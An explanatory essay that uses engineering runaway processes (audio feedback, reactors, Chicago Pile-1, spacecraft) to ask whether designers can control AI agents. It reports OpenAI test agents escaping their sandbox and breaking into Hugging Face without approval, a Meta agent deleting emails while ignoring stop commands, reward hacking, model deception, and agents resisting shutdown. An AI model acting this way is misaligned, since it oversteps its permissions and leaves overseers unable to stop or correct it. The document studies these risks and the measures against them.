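# Does designing a system mean we can control it? The evidence from runaway processes in engineering

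## How a designed process runs away, and when it cannot be brought back

A process runs away when its growth feeds further growth until something outside the operators' control stops it. Nuclear reactors have run away, and so have batches of reacting chemicals and automatic trading programs. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread in the same way. Biologists have also built gene drives, genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. People designed all of these, but knowing how a process works and how to shut it off may not be enough to control it.

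In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) wrote that people of his day commonly assumed a machine "must remain continually subject to man" because people had made it, and that they could interfere with it or change policy at any moment. He rejected this view outright, largely because machines can act so fast that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has done it.

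People now make the same inference about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting through software tools, with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) characterises agents by four capabilities (perception, planning, memory and execution) and warns that pre-release tests alone are a poor guide to how an agent will behave in use.

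### Four things "control" can mean

People use "control" to mean predicting what a system will do, steering it while it runs, stopping it, or undoing what it has done. Engineers mostly mean steering. Casper and Mindermann describe control in engineering as regulating a running system towards a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through feedback. In ordinary talk, "we can control it" more often means that somebody can turn it off. A designer may have any one of these abilities and lack the others.

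Predicting a runaway does not by itself stop it. In *A Nuclear Reactor*, the reactor engineer Reisch (2007) recalls his doctoral work in the mid-1960s on a planned heavy-water reactor. Nobody had yet settled the design parameters, so he ran the equations over a range of values. For some of them, a small disturbance made the power swing ever more widely or sent the neutron count up in an avalanche. The forecast was useful because the reactor was still on paper and the designers could choose other values. If someone had built the reactor with the bad values, the forecast would still have been correct, but it would not have slowed the reaction.

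The checkers programs of the 1950s were the opposite case. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. He was right if control means prediction, but the programmers could still stop them by cutting the power.

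The computers that stabilised Grumman's X-29, an American research aircraft, could not safely be switched off in flight. The aircraft was deliberately unstable, because an unstable airframe wastes less lift on keeping itself level. Once disturbed, its nose would swing further and further away, too fast for a pilot to manage by hand for long, so the computers corrected it continuously. If the controller on such an aircraft fails, writes the control engineer Stein (2003), "you eject or you die". The computers controlled the X-29 very well, and it made 374 test flights without incident.

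An operator who can stop a process may still be unable to undo its effects. Wiener imagines a bottle factory with a program to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner can halt the line at any time, but he still goes bankrupt because by the time he learns he should have stopped six months ago, the warehouse is full of bottles that nobody will buy. Casper and Mindermann separate these abilities similarly for AI agents. They want operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and they make whoever runs the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and reverting its effects.

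People who design a system can usually predict some of what it will do, because they know how its parts behave. But steering it, stopping it or undoing what it has done requires equipment, access and time, and drawing up the plans doesn't provide any of these.

### Feedback, growth rate and threshold

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects that process. In negative feedback, a change produces an opposing change. When a room warms, for example, the thermostat turns off the heater and the room cools again. In positive feedback, a change produces more change in the same direction. The howl of a microphone is a familiar example. The microphone picks up a voice, the amplifier boosts it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the walls reflect some of that sound back into the microphone to be amplified again.

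If each trip round the loop returns the sound at nine-tenths of its strength, it dies away, and if each trip returns it slightly stronger, it builds. The ratio of the sound's strength after one trip to its strength before is its multiplication factor, which acousticians call the loop gain. For things that come in units, such as neutrons or copies of a program, the multiplication factor is the average number of new ones each one causes. A process passes from dying down to growing at a factor of 1, which is called the threshold. For sound to build, the returning wave must also arrive in step with the wave already there (van Waterschoot and Moonen, 2011, *Fifty Years of Acoustic Feedback Control*), which is why a howl settles on particular pitches.

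The physicist Manfred Schroeder, whose analysis van Waterschoot and Moonen report, calculated that a room's response has a peak about every 10 hertz, and that a peak can stand 10 decibels above the average, or roughly three times the amplitude. The highest peak at which the waves line up sets the threshold, so an operator who went by the average would turn the amplifier up too far. Operators therefore keep a margin between normal operation and the threshold. The usual advice is 2 to 3 decibels, which lets the gain rise by a quarter to two-fifths before the howl begins. With a smaller margin the system is still stable, but listeners start to hear it ring.

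The multiplication factor determines whether the process grows, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. *Understanding Acoustic Feedback & Suppressors* (Troxel, 2005) gives the example of a loop half a decibel above threshold, where each pass multiplies the sound by about 1.06. The howl gains 50 decibels per second if each pass takes 10 milliseconds, but only 5 decibels per second if each pass takes 100 milliseconds.

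The growth rate, written *a*, expresses this as the fraction by which the process grows per unit of time. For a factor *m* and a round of length τ,

a = ln(m) / τ

and the time the process takes to double is ln(2)/a, or about 0.69/a. Troxel's fast howl has a growth rate of about 5.8 per second and doubles every 0.12 seconds. The slow one doubles every 1.2 seconds. Both are equally far above the threshold, and only one of them leaves anybody time to reach for the volume control.

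A howl can grow even when the gain is only slightly too high. In another of Troxel's examples, the loudspeaker is 15 feet from the microphone and the howl grows by 6 decibels every second, which means it doubles. The gain is only 0.09 decibels too high, or about one per cent. Turning it down by that much stops the growth, and turning it down a little more makes the howl fade.

This makes howl unusually easy to reverse for a runaway process. The volume control acts directly on the multiplication factor, so the same small movement works whether the howl is faint or deafening. Even so, understanding the loop has not made howl easy to manage. Van Waterschoot and Moonen found that after fifty years of research on automatic suppressors, many sound technicians still preferred to control howl by hand, because the automatic devices sometimes let it through or took longer to remove it.

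### The point of no return

Many processes offer no equivalent of the volume control. The operators have something that pushes back at a limited rate, such as a cooling system that can carry away only so much heat each minute. The simplest model of that situation has two terms:

dx/dt = ax − u

Here *x* is the size of the disturbance, such as the excess heat in a vessel, and *ax* is the growth that the disturbance itself causes. The correction *u* cannot exceed a maximum *U*, called the control authority.

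Suppose the operators respond at full strength, so that u = U. The disturbance shrinks if ax is smaller than U and grows if ax is larger. The dividing line is at

x = U/a

The point of no return is U/a. Below that value, the correction shrinks the disturbance, and does so faster as the disturbance gets smaller. Above it, the disturbance grows whatever the operators do, and the correction falls further short every minute.

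If a disturbance grows at a rate of 0.5 per minute, doubling about every 83 seconds without cooling, and the cooling system can remove 100 units a minute, then cooling can reverse only disturbances smaller than 100/0.5, or 200 units. An operator watching the gauge would have trouble telling a disturbance of 190 from one of 210 at the start. With the same cooling, the smaller one is gone in six minutes, while the larger one has reached 400 and is still accelerating.

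That calculation assumes an instant response. Real operators have to notice the fault, decide what it is and act, and equipment takes time to bite. Wiener's illustration was a driver whose car hits the wall before he has reacted to the sight of it. His brakes may have been in perfect order. If the response takes a time *T*, the disturbance multiplies by e^(aT) before any correction begins. To be recoverable at that moment, it must have started out smaller than

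(U/a) e^(−aT)

With the same growth rate and the same cooling system, the limits are as follows.

| Response time | Growth before correction begins | Largest recoverable starting disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | 200 units |
| 2 minutes | × 2.7 | about 74 units |
| 5 minutes | × 12 | about 16 units |
| 10 minutes | × 148 | about 1.3 units |

A ten-minute delay allows a little over seven doublings and eliminates more than 99 per cent of the recoverable range. Stronger equipment helps little. Doubling U only doubles the limit, from 1.3 units to 2.7, and responding 83 seconds sooner achieves the same. To restore the original 200-unit limit with a ten-minute delay, the operators would need a cooling system 148 times as powerful. Slowing the process is much more effective. Halving the growth rate raises the ten-minute limit to about 33 units, because *a* is in the exponent.

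The designer of this plant can know every number in the calculation and still lose control of the plant. If the response takes ten minutes, a disturbance of 2 units will grow to about 297 by the time the cooling starts, well past the limit of 200. The designer could work this out years ahead and change the growth rate, the control authority or the response time before anyone switches the plant on. Once the fault has begun, the same knowledge only lets the designer predict what will happen.

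In control theory, a linear system is "controllable" if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Hu and Lin (2001) point out in *Null Controllability* that this input may be larger than the equipment can deliver. A plant can therefore be controllable by this definition and still be impossible to recover from some states. Hu and Lin use the term "null controllable region" for the set of states from which the equipment can bring the system back to rest. In the cooling example, with no delay, this region includes every disturbance below 200 units and none above.

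Stein argues that this result holds for any unstable system whose correction has an upper limit. There is always some starting state so far out that even the full correction cannot turn the system round, as the operators of the Chernobyl reactor found in 1986. Even control specialists can overlook this. In his foreword to Stein's 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, Karl Åström recalled young control scientists telling him they had believed that only controllability and observability (the ability to work out a system's state from measurements of it) mattered.

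### What the model leaves out

The model uses a constant growth rate. If the process changes while it runs, a safety calculation that was correct at the start may no longer hold. Because growth is exponential, a small change in the rate has a large effect on the limit. If the growth rate in the example drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 per minute, the ten-minute limit falls from 1.3 units to about 0.4. Casper and Mindermann raise this problem for AI agents, which retain information across sessions and take in new material as they work, and so may stop behaving like the version that was tested and approved. They call for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on its reports.

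The model also assumes a single disturbance in one place, where the correction can reach all of it. A process that copies itself breaks that assumption. Operators may have ample authority over the original but none over a copy on a machine they cannot enter, so U is zero for that copy. Copies and agents can also act on one another. One hazard of running many agents together, according to Casper and Mindermann, is cascading failure that compounds through shared components and feedback loops. In that case the growth rate may be a property of the group, which a test of one agent would not reveal.

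Finally, heat does not try to disable the cooling system, and the model takes U as fixed whatever the process does. Casper and Mindermann warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get round a shutdown to preserve its goals, so they want the override to sit outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with it. In the model, an agent that disabled every override would reduce both U and the point of no return to zero.

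## The view that what people build stays under their control

*Science* published Wiener's article in May 1960 and, in September, a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written the best known of the checkers programs that worried Wiener. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed believed either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

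Samuel's view did not soften with age. He opened the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), written after Wiener's death, he called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and judged the fears "largely unjustified".

By then, two decades of fairly harmless computing supported Samuel's view. But in the same comments he concedes that Wiener could not have foreseen how computers would develop. In 1952 Wiener had been as relaxed as Samuel, because he expected computers to stay far below the brain in complexity. So although computers had done little harm, their growth had already surprised one of the people best placed to predict it.

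The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most detailed current version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, and they leave out military AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and later founded the company AMI Labs, also expects people to stay in control. He thinks machines will eventually match people in every domain, but says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems do research better than scientists.

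LeCun applied this view to an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He called their sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to hold them, "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents were "totally preventable".

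That reply treats two arguments as one, and people who share LeCun's view often add a third. The argument from origin is that people put in everything that comes out of a system. The argument from iteration is that engineers find the faults and redesign, as they did with aircraft. The argument from ownership is that people keep control of the power supply, the hardware and the permissions. Each argument can fail independently of the others.

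### Nothing comes out that nobody put in

A process can run away without having a will. When a microphone howls, everything in the sound comes from a voice and from equipment that a technician connected. Reactors have also run away, though no reactor has ever had intentions. Samuel's premise is therefore not enough to give designers control.

The premise does establish who should answer for the result. Forlini reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". That seems reasonable, but a company can be fully responsible for something it had no means of stopping at the time.

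Most of the difficulty lies in Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions. A programmer can write down a goal and a set of rules without knowing what follows from them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It ended up circling one area indefinitely and hitting the same targets, never reaching the finish line. The circling followed from the scoring its designers had put in. On Samuel's account, it was therefore an intention derived from theirs, which is a strange way to describe something they neither wanted nor had thought of.

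People can also build a fault into a system without noticing it. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, and the data it learned from included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in testing because its predictions partly reflected the doctors' own conclusions. In hospitals, where that information was not available in advance, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

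Samuel could point to rules that a programmer had specified, but nobody writes the behaviour of a modern model line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that in machine learning the programmer collects training examples instead of devising the logic for each new task. LeCun describes a later stage of training for language models, in which the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that the good ones score higher. The raters never write a rule for cases they have not seen. People can always ask questions that raise such cases, and LeCun says that a system that appeared amazingly smart then produces nonsense. The model's output still derives entirely from what was put in, but that was a mass of examples and ratings, and nobody had worked out what they implied for every case.

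LeCun may well be right that the Hugging Face agents were pursuing the task OpenAI set them. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes them as getting into Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. If both accounts are right, the agents carried out an assigned task using a method no one had approved.

LeCun has proposed a way to close this gap. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, meaning further training on selected examples. According to Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue an explicit objective within built-in guardrails. People would write both the objective and the guardrails, which would bring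 back something like Samuel's situation.

But this promise is about machines that do not exist yet, and LeCun himself says that building them will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He has been much less reassuring about language models than his reputation suggests. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a commentary on some of his older slides, notes that he, like many safety researchers, considers models that write one word after another uncontrollable. He thinks they are too weak to be a threat, so his confidence about the systems people use now has rested largely on what they cannot do.

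An explicit objective also caused the boat to go round in circles. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training an agent to maximise one objective over a long period is notorious for causing trouble, though they expect such agents to be useless in the real world more often than dangerous. A guardrail could have stopped the circling, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

### Engineers find the fault and redesign

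People who hold this view often cite aircraft. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. On the same day, he reportedly said that the recent incidents involving AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*).

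Narayanan and Kapoor expect a machine that takes orders too literally to fail early, while its failures do little harm, because organisations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has behaved well in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". Self-driving cars were developed through a repeated loop of driving, collecting data and improving the car. This took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours for the equivalent loop.

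They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. This is a fair example of iteration, but engineers can redesign a system after a failure only if they notice the failure and survive it. In this case everybody saw the market fall, and the market survived.

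So far, AI failures have mostly been survivable, though not always because testing was good. Early on, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not anticipated conversations of more than a handful of turns. They cite this as a failure that seems extremely obvious in hindsight but that testers missed, and they call it fortunate that the application was not very consequential.

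The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit into their account. They see the risks of AI as arising mainly when people deploy it, and much less while people develop it, which is why slow adoption reassures them. But the agents broke out of OpenAI's internal testing environment, where failures should do little damage if the argument from iteration is right. A defender can answer that the damage was still small enough for iteration to work as intended, since nobody permanently lost control of anything and OpenAI overhauled its response system afterwards. But developers still have to make a test safe before they can use it to find failures safely.

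Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the French institute Inria and professor emeritus at Berkeley, blames the break-in mainly on "bad engineering practices" (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, interview with Cerf, 2026). He says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong, whereas OpenAI let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged it. If Jordan is right, the incident was preventable, as LeCun says, but designing the agents was not enough to control them. Control depended on good engineering practices, which OpenAI could neglect, and chemical plants have had runaway reactions too.

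Whether failures stay survivable depends a good deal on how suddenly capabilities turn into effects. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that the effects won't be sudden. Among the later essays listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, one from May 2025 is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". In effect, they assume that AI has no threshold like that of a howling microphone, where one per cent more gain turns a fading echo into a growing one. Another essay, from May 2026, urges readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance", and Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* say of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. It also denies that control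 is sufficient without alignment, which means matching a system's aims to those of the people who make and use it.

Noticing a failure is a separate problem, because a system might behave well during testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already turned up in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that a developer can stop a deceptive model, examine its internals and change its parameters, whereas an employer cannot inspect or adjust the mind of an employee suspected of lying. Advances in AI also improve the tools for catching deception.

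This is a real advantage, and nothing comparable exists for a human adversary, but it is less clear how much it helps. Developers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers do. Narayanan and Kapoor say the value of the advantage depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. They write that "we are not there yet" on methods that would catch errors like the one in Epic's sepsis tool.

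The two camps of optimists disagree about reshaping a model through training. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor find that training models to refuse misuse has proved "extremely brittle", and they doubt that anyone can fix this. When a user requests a persuasive email, no amount of training lets the model distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the main defences outside the model, such as in email filters and secure browsers.

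### People own the machine

President Trump put the argument from ownership briefly in a remark quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026): people "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios objects that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. But the argument does not really need one. An AI agent runs on chips that somebody bought and electricity that somebody pays for, and it uses passwords that somebody issued. The owner can withdraw any of these, but control depends on doing so in time.

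OpenAI's agents are close to a pure test of this view. According to *On the Loose*, their weights (the numbers that make up a model) stayed on OpenAI's own computers while the agents reached out over the internet, so the company had every means of stopping them. But nobody there knew that there was anything to stop. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), and it emerged only later that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

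Noticing a problem at once may not be enough either. In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, describes a safety director at Meta who watched her own AI agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop. As a defender of the ownership argument would say, she should have cut off its access instead, because that doesn't depend on the agent obeying her. But the agent keeps deleting emails until its owner does so. Owners also cannot safely switch off some machines, like the X-29, while they are in use.

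The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises, in April and June 2025, that simulated a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI lab. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. These simulations are better evidence of how people had prepared than of how any particular agent would behave.

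The defenders' best answer is that the delay can be fixed. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that is right, OpenAI lacked only an alarm in July. But the estimate of more than a day comes from applying the new system to an attack OpenAI had already studied, and the next attack may look different.

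Narayanan and Kapoor add that few real tasks require superhuman speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. This describes a reactor's normal operation well, but the operators at Chernobyl were also in charge of the whole reactor, and it still reached a state where they could not bring it back under control.

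Of the controls that owners have over a system, permissions depend least on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what its task requires. An agent without internet access cannot misuse it, however fast the agent works or however slowly its owners react. But people have to build such barriers correctly, and the agents found holes in OpenAI's sandbox, which was a barrier of this kind.

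Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an agent might escape and copy itself. They treat this as part of the risk from misaligned AI, whose catastrophic forms they consider speculative. Their defence against an escaped agent is at the places it might attack, and they recommend hardening important systems against both human and AI attackers. The events of July give this approach some support, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But a different company had designed the agents and owned the computers they ran on, and it found out afterwards.

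## The view that a self-amplifying process can escape its designers

In July 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know there was anything to stop. Wiener had based his argument on this kind of failure in 1960.

According to Wiener, people were confident that they could always interfere with a machine because they believed that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Samuel later defended this belief. Wiener rejected it, but he argued mainly against the idea that people could always interfere, and that argument works even if Samuel was right.

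He concedes that people perhaps cannot build a machine whose behaviour they would never understand. But understanding it can take longer than the machine takes to do its work, and he allows that it might take years or even generations. Even a machine that is no cleverer than anybody can finish its task before people raise a sound objection, if it works faster than they do. To prevent a disaster, people have to understand what the machine is doing as quickly as it acts.

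Learning makes a program harder for its programmer to understand. The simplest game-playing programs of Wiener's day scored each move with fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and command of the board. A learning program periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to favour the factors associated with winning. Its programmer had chosen the factors, but he no longer followed many of the steps in its decisions or knew the aim of its play at a given moment.

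An off switch does not solve this, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compares an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no sense of his body's position. Wiener also retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. There was a charm to stop the broom, but if the boy had had to look it up in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

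In the terms of the cooling example, this argument is mostly about the response time, *T*, and hardly about the control authority, *U*. It also applies to processes that don't amplify themselves. Wiener's bottle factory could have made bottles at a steady rate, and it would have stopped as soon as the owner gave the order. In a runaway, a slow response has the further effect of letting the process get closer to the point of no return.

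Wiener advised that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. His worst case was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and compared wanting one to a Roman wanting a clever slave.

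### What makes an engineering problem hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, made a much more drastic version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, defines the engineering task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

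The chapter compares this task with three other kinds of engineering, as Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare. Engineers often discover defects in a space probe only after launch, when nobody can reach it. The reaction in a nuclear reactor amplifies itself and can escalate faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. In computer security, an intelligent attacker looks for the one unusual case that the defenders overlooked. A superintelligence could combine all these difficulties, and the attacker might be the system that the defences were meant to contain.

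AI could amplify itself if companies built systems that do AI research, those systems produced better ones, and so on. *The Problem*, a statement of the case by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, gives two reasons to expect each round of this loop to be short. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can redesign software quickly even after they have released it. If each round brings a larger improvement than the one before, shorter rounds would make growth faster, just as a shorter path between loudspeaker and microphone makes a howl build faster.

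*Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) returns to space probes. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had foreseen that they might need to repair it from Earth, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers lost their only way of correcting the lander even though they still knew how it worked.

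The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could learn from earlier missions and test equipment on the ground, and its engineers knew the relevant physics about as precisely as anyone could. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast these examples as control problems, in which a system drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. Viking's controllers could no longer correct anything, while the Mars Observer's controllers still could but had no sensor to detect the vapour building up.

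Neither spacecraft case involved a self-amplifying process. Yudkowsky and Soares use a reactor that did not go wrong as their example of one.

### Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1 was, by most definitions, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi directed its construction in 1942 in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. It contained 330 tonnes of graphite in 45,000 blocks, 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide and 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal.

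In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe safety arrangements that would horrify a modern inspector. General Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, had ordered a separate building for the experiment outside the city, but construction had fallen behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, who was hosting the work, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. High school dropouts stacked the bricks to earn money before the army drafted them. The pile sat inside a rubber enclosure, with no steel vessel or concrete containment building.

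Fermi, however, knew how adding bricks of uranium and graphite would affect the pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. Adding bricks raised the multiplication factor, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If the factor stayed below 1, the pile would only get a little warm, but above 1 the radiation would keep rising.

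On 2 December Fermi ordered a control rod, a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it, pulled out another twelve inches. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so withdrawing it raised the multiplication factor. The readings had levelled off after earlier withdrawals, but Fermi announced beforehand that this time they would "climb and continue to climb", and they did. Yudkowsky and Soares put the multiplication factor at 1.0006 and say that the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Fourteen doublings give a 16,384-fold increase, which agrees with the rise of about 16,000 times that they report. Fermi then shut the pile down.

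### Delayed neutrons and the 0.65 per cent margin

With a factor of 1.0006, the danger depends on how long each round takes. In a graphite pile, a neutron typically takes about a thousandth of a second to reach another uranium atom and split it. If every round took that long, the growth formula gives a doubling about every 1.2 seconds, and the pile would have completed its fourteen doublings in about 16 seconds. The doublings actually took 28 minutes because a few of the neutrons arrive late.

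About 99.35 per cent of the neutrons from fission are prompt neutrons, which come out at once. The other 0.65 per cent or so are delayed neutrons, which the fission fragments release as they decay, seconds to minutes later, according to Homo Deus Lab's teaching page *Nuclear Reactor Control*. Although few, delayed neutrons arrive so late that they greatly increase the average time between one round of fissions and the next.

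This also allows a rough check on the Chicago figures. A factor of 1.0006 and a doubling time of two minutes imply an average round of about a tenth of a second. If the delayed neutrons account for nearly all of that time, their average delay must be about 16 seconds, which is within Homo Deus Lab's range. The figures are consistent, though the formula can't confirm them exactly because it treats all rounds as equally long.

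The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while its growth depends on them. At a total factor of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. A chain of prompt neutrons therefore dies out, and the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appear. When the total factor reaches about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of 1 and can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Physicists call this condition prompt criticality.

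Chicago Pile-1 therefore had two thresholds. Its chain reaction would grow instead of settling once the neutron multiplication factor passed 1, and would grow too fast for anyone to control by hand once the factor passed about 1.0065. Fermi raised the factor about a tenth of the way from the first threshold to the second.

| Multiplication factor | What governs the growth | Time to double | Time for a 16,000-fold rise |
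|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | Delayed neutrons | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1.02 | Prompt neutrons | about 0.05 seconds | about 0.7 seconds |

The first row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's figures. If an operator takes five seconds to push in a rod, the radiation rises by about 3 per cent in that time. The second row assumes that each prompt round takes a thousandth of a second and that nothing damps the reaction, so the surge is over before the operator has moved.

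### What the pile proves about understanding

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding prevented a disaster at the Chicago pile, with very little help from the usual safety measures. They ask the reader to imagine the pile without Fermi or anyone else who knew what was happening inside it. Inspectors could have watched the bricks all day, and a handbook could have required certified operators to stack them, but nobody would have known how far to pull the rod.

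The young men who stacked the bricks physically built the pile, but this did not teach them how to control it. The case therefore counts against the inference that people who make a system can control it, even though this particular process stayed under control.

Fermi needed more than understanding to control the pile. He had a cadmium rod that lowered the multiplication factor directly, much as a volume control lowers the gain in audio feedback. Delayed neutrons, which nobody designed, also made the reaction slow enough to steer by hand. If all the neutrons had been prompt, he would have known that he could not steer it that way, and the sensible response would have been to find another way to regulate the pile or not build it.

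Yudkowsky thinks good engineers often do refuse. In his 2026 essay he imagines asking a nuclear engineer for a reactor that uses plain water as its only neutron absorber. The engineer says no, though someone who did not understand reactors might accept the job. Water also slows neutrons, which helps the reaction along, and carries away heat, so any change in the flow alters several things at once. Operators also cannot add or remove water nearly as quickly as they can drop a well-designed control rod.

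Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi might also have been wrong. They mention the Castle Bravo bomb test, whose designers understood a great deal and still got three times the yield they expected. They write that America would now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" if some unknown effect had pushed the pile's neutron multiplication factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could dump in the emergency cadmium. Fermi ran the pile at very low power, which avoided many complications that appear in reactors powerful enough to be useful.

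Controlling a process may not always require understanding it in such detail. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI points out that fast control can make up for poor prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion machine is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but quite simple controllers hold it in place because they react quickly. This is a good objection to the idea that people must predict a process to steer it. It is less reassuring when the controller is a person, because people cannot speed up to match the process. Kraus suggests something similar for AI, with cheap, fast language models continuously reviewing what more powerful systems write and remember. Somebody would have to make sure that those monitors worked.

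Fermi understood the process well enough to know where the dangerous region began, and that his equipment was good enough as long as he stayed short of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well. According to Kraus, they describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted" and compare its developers with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

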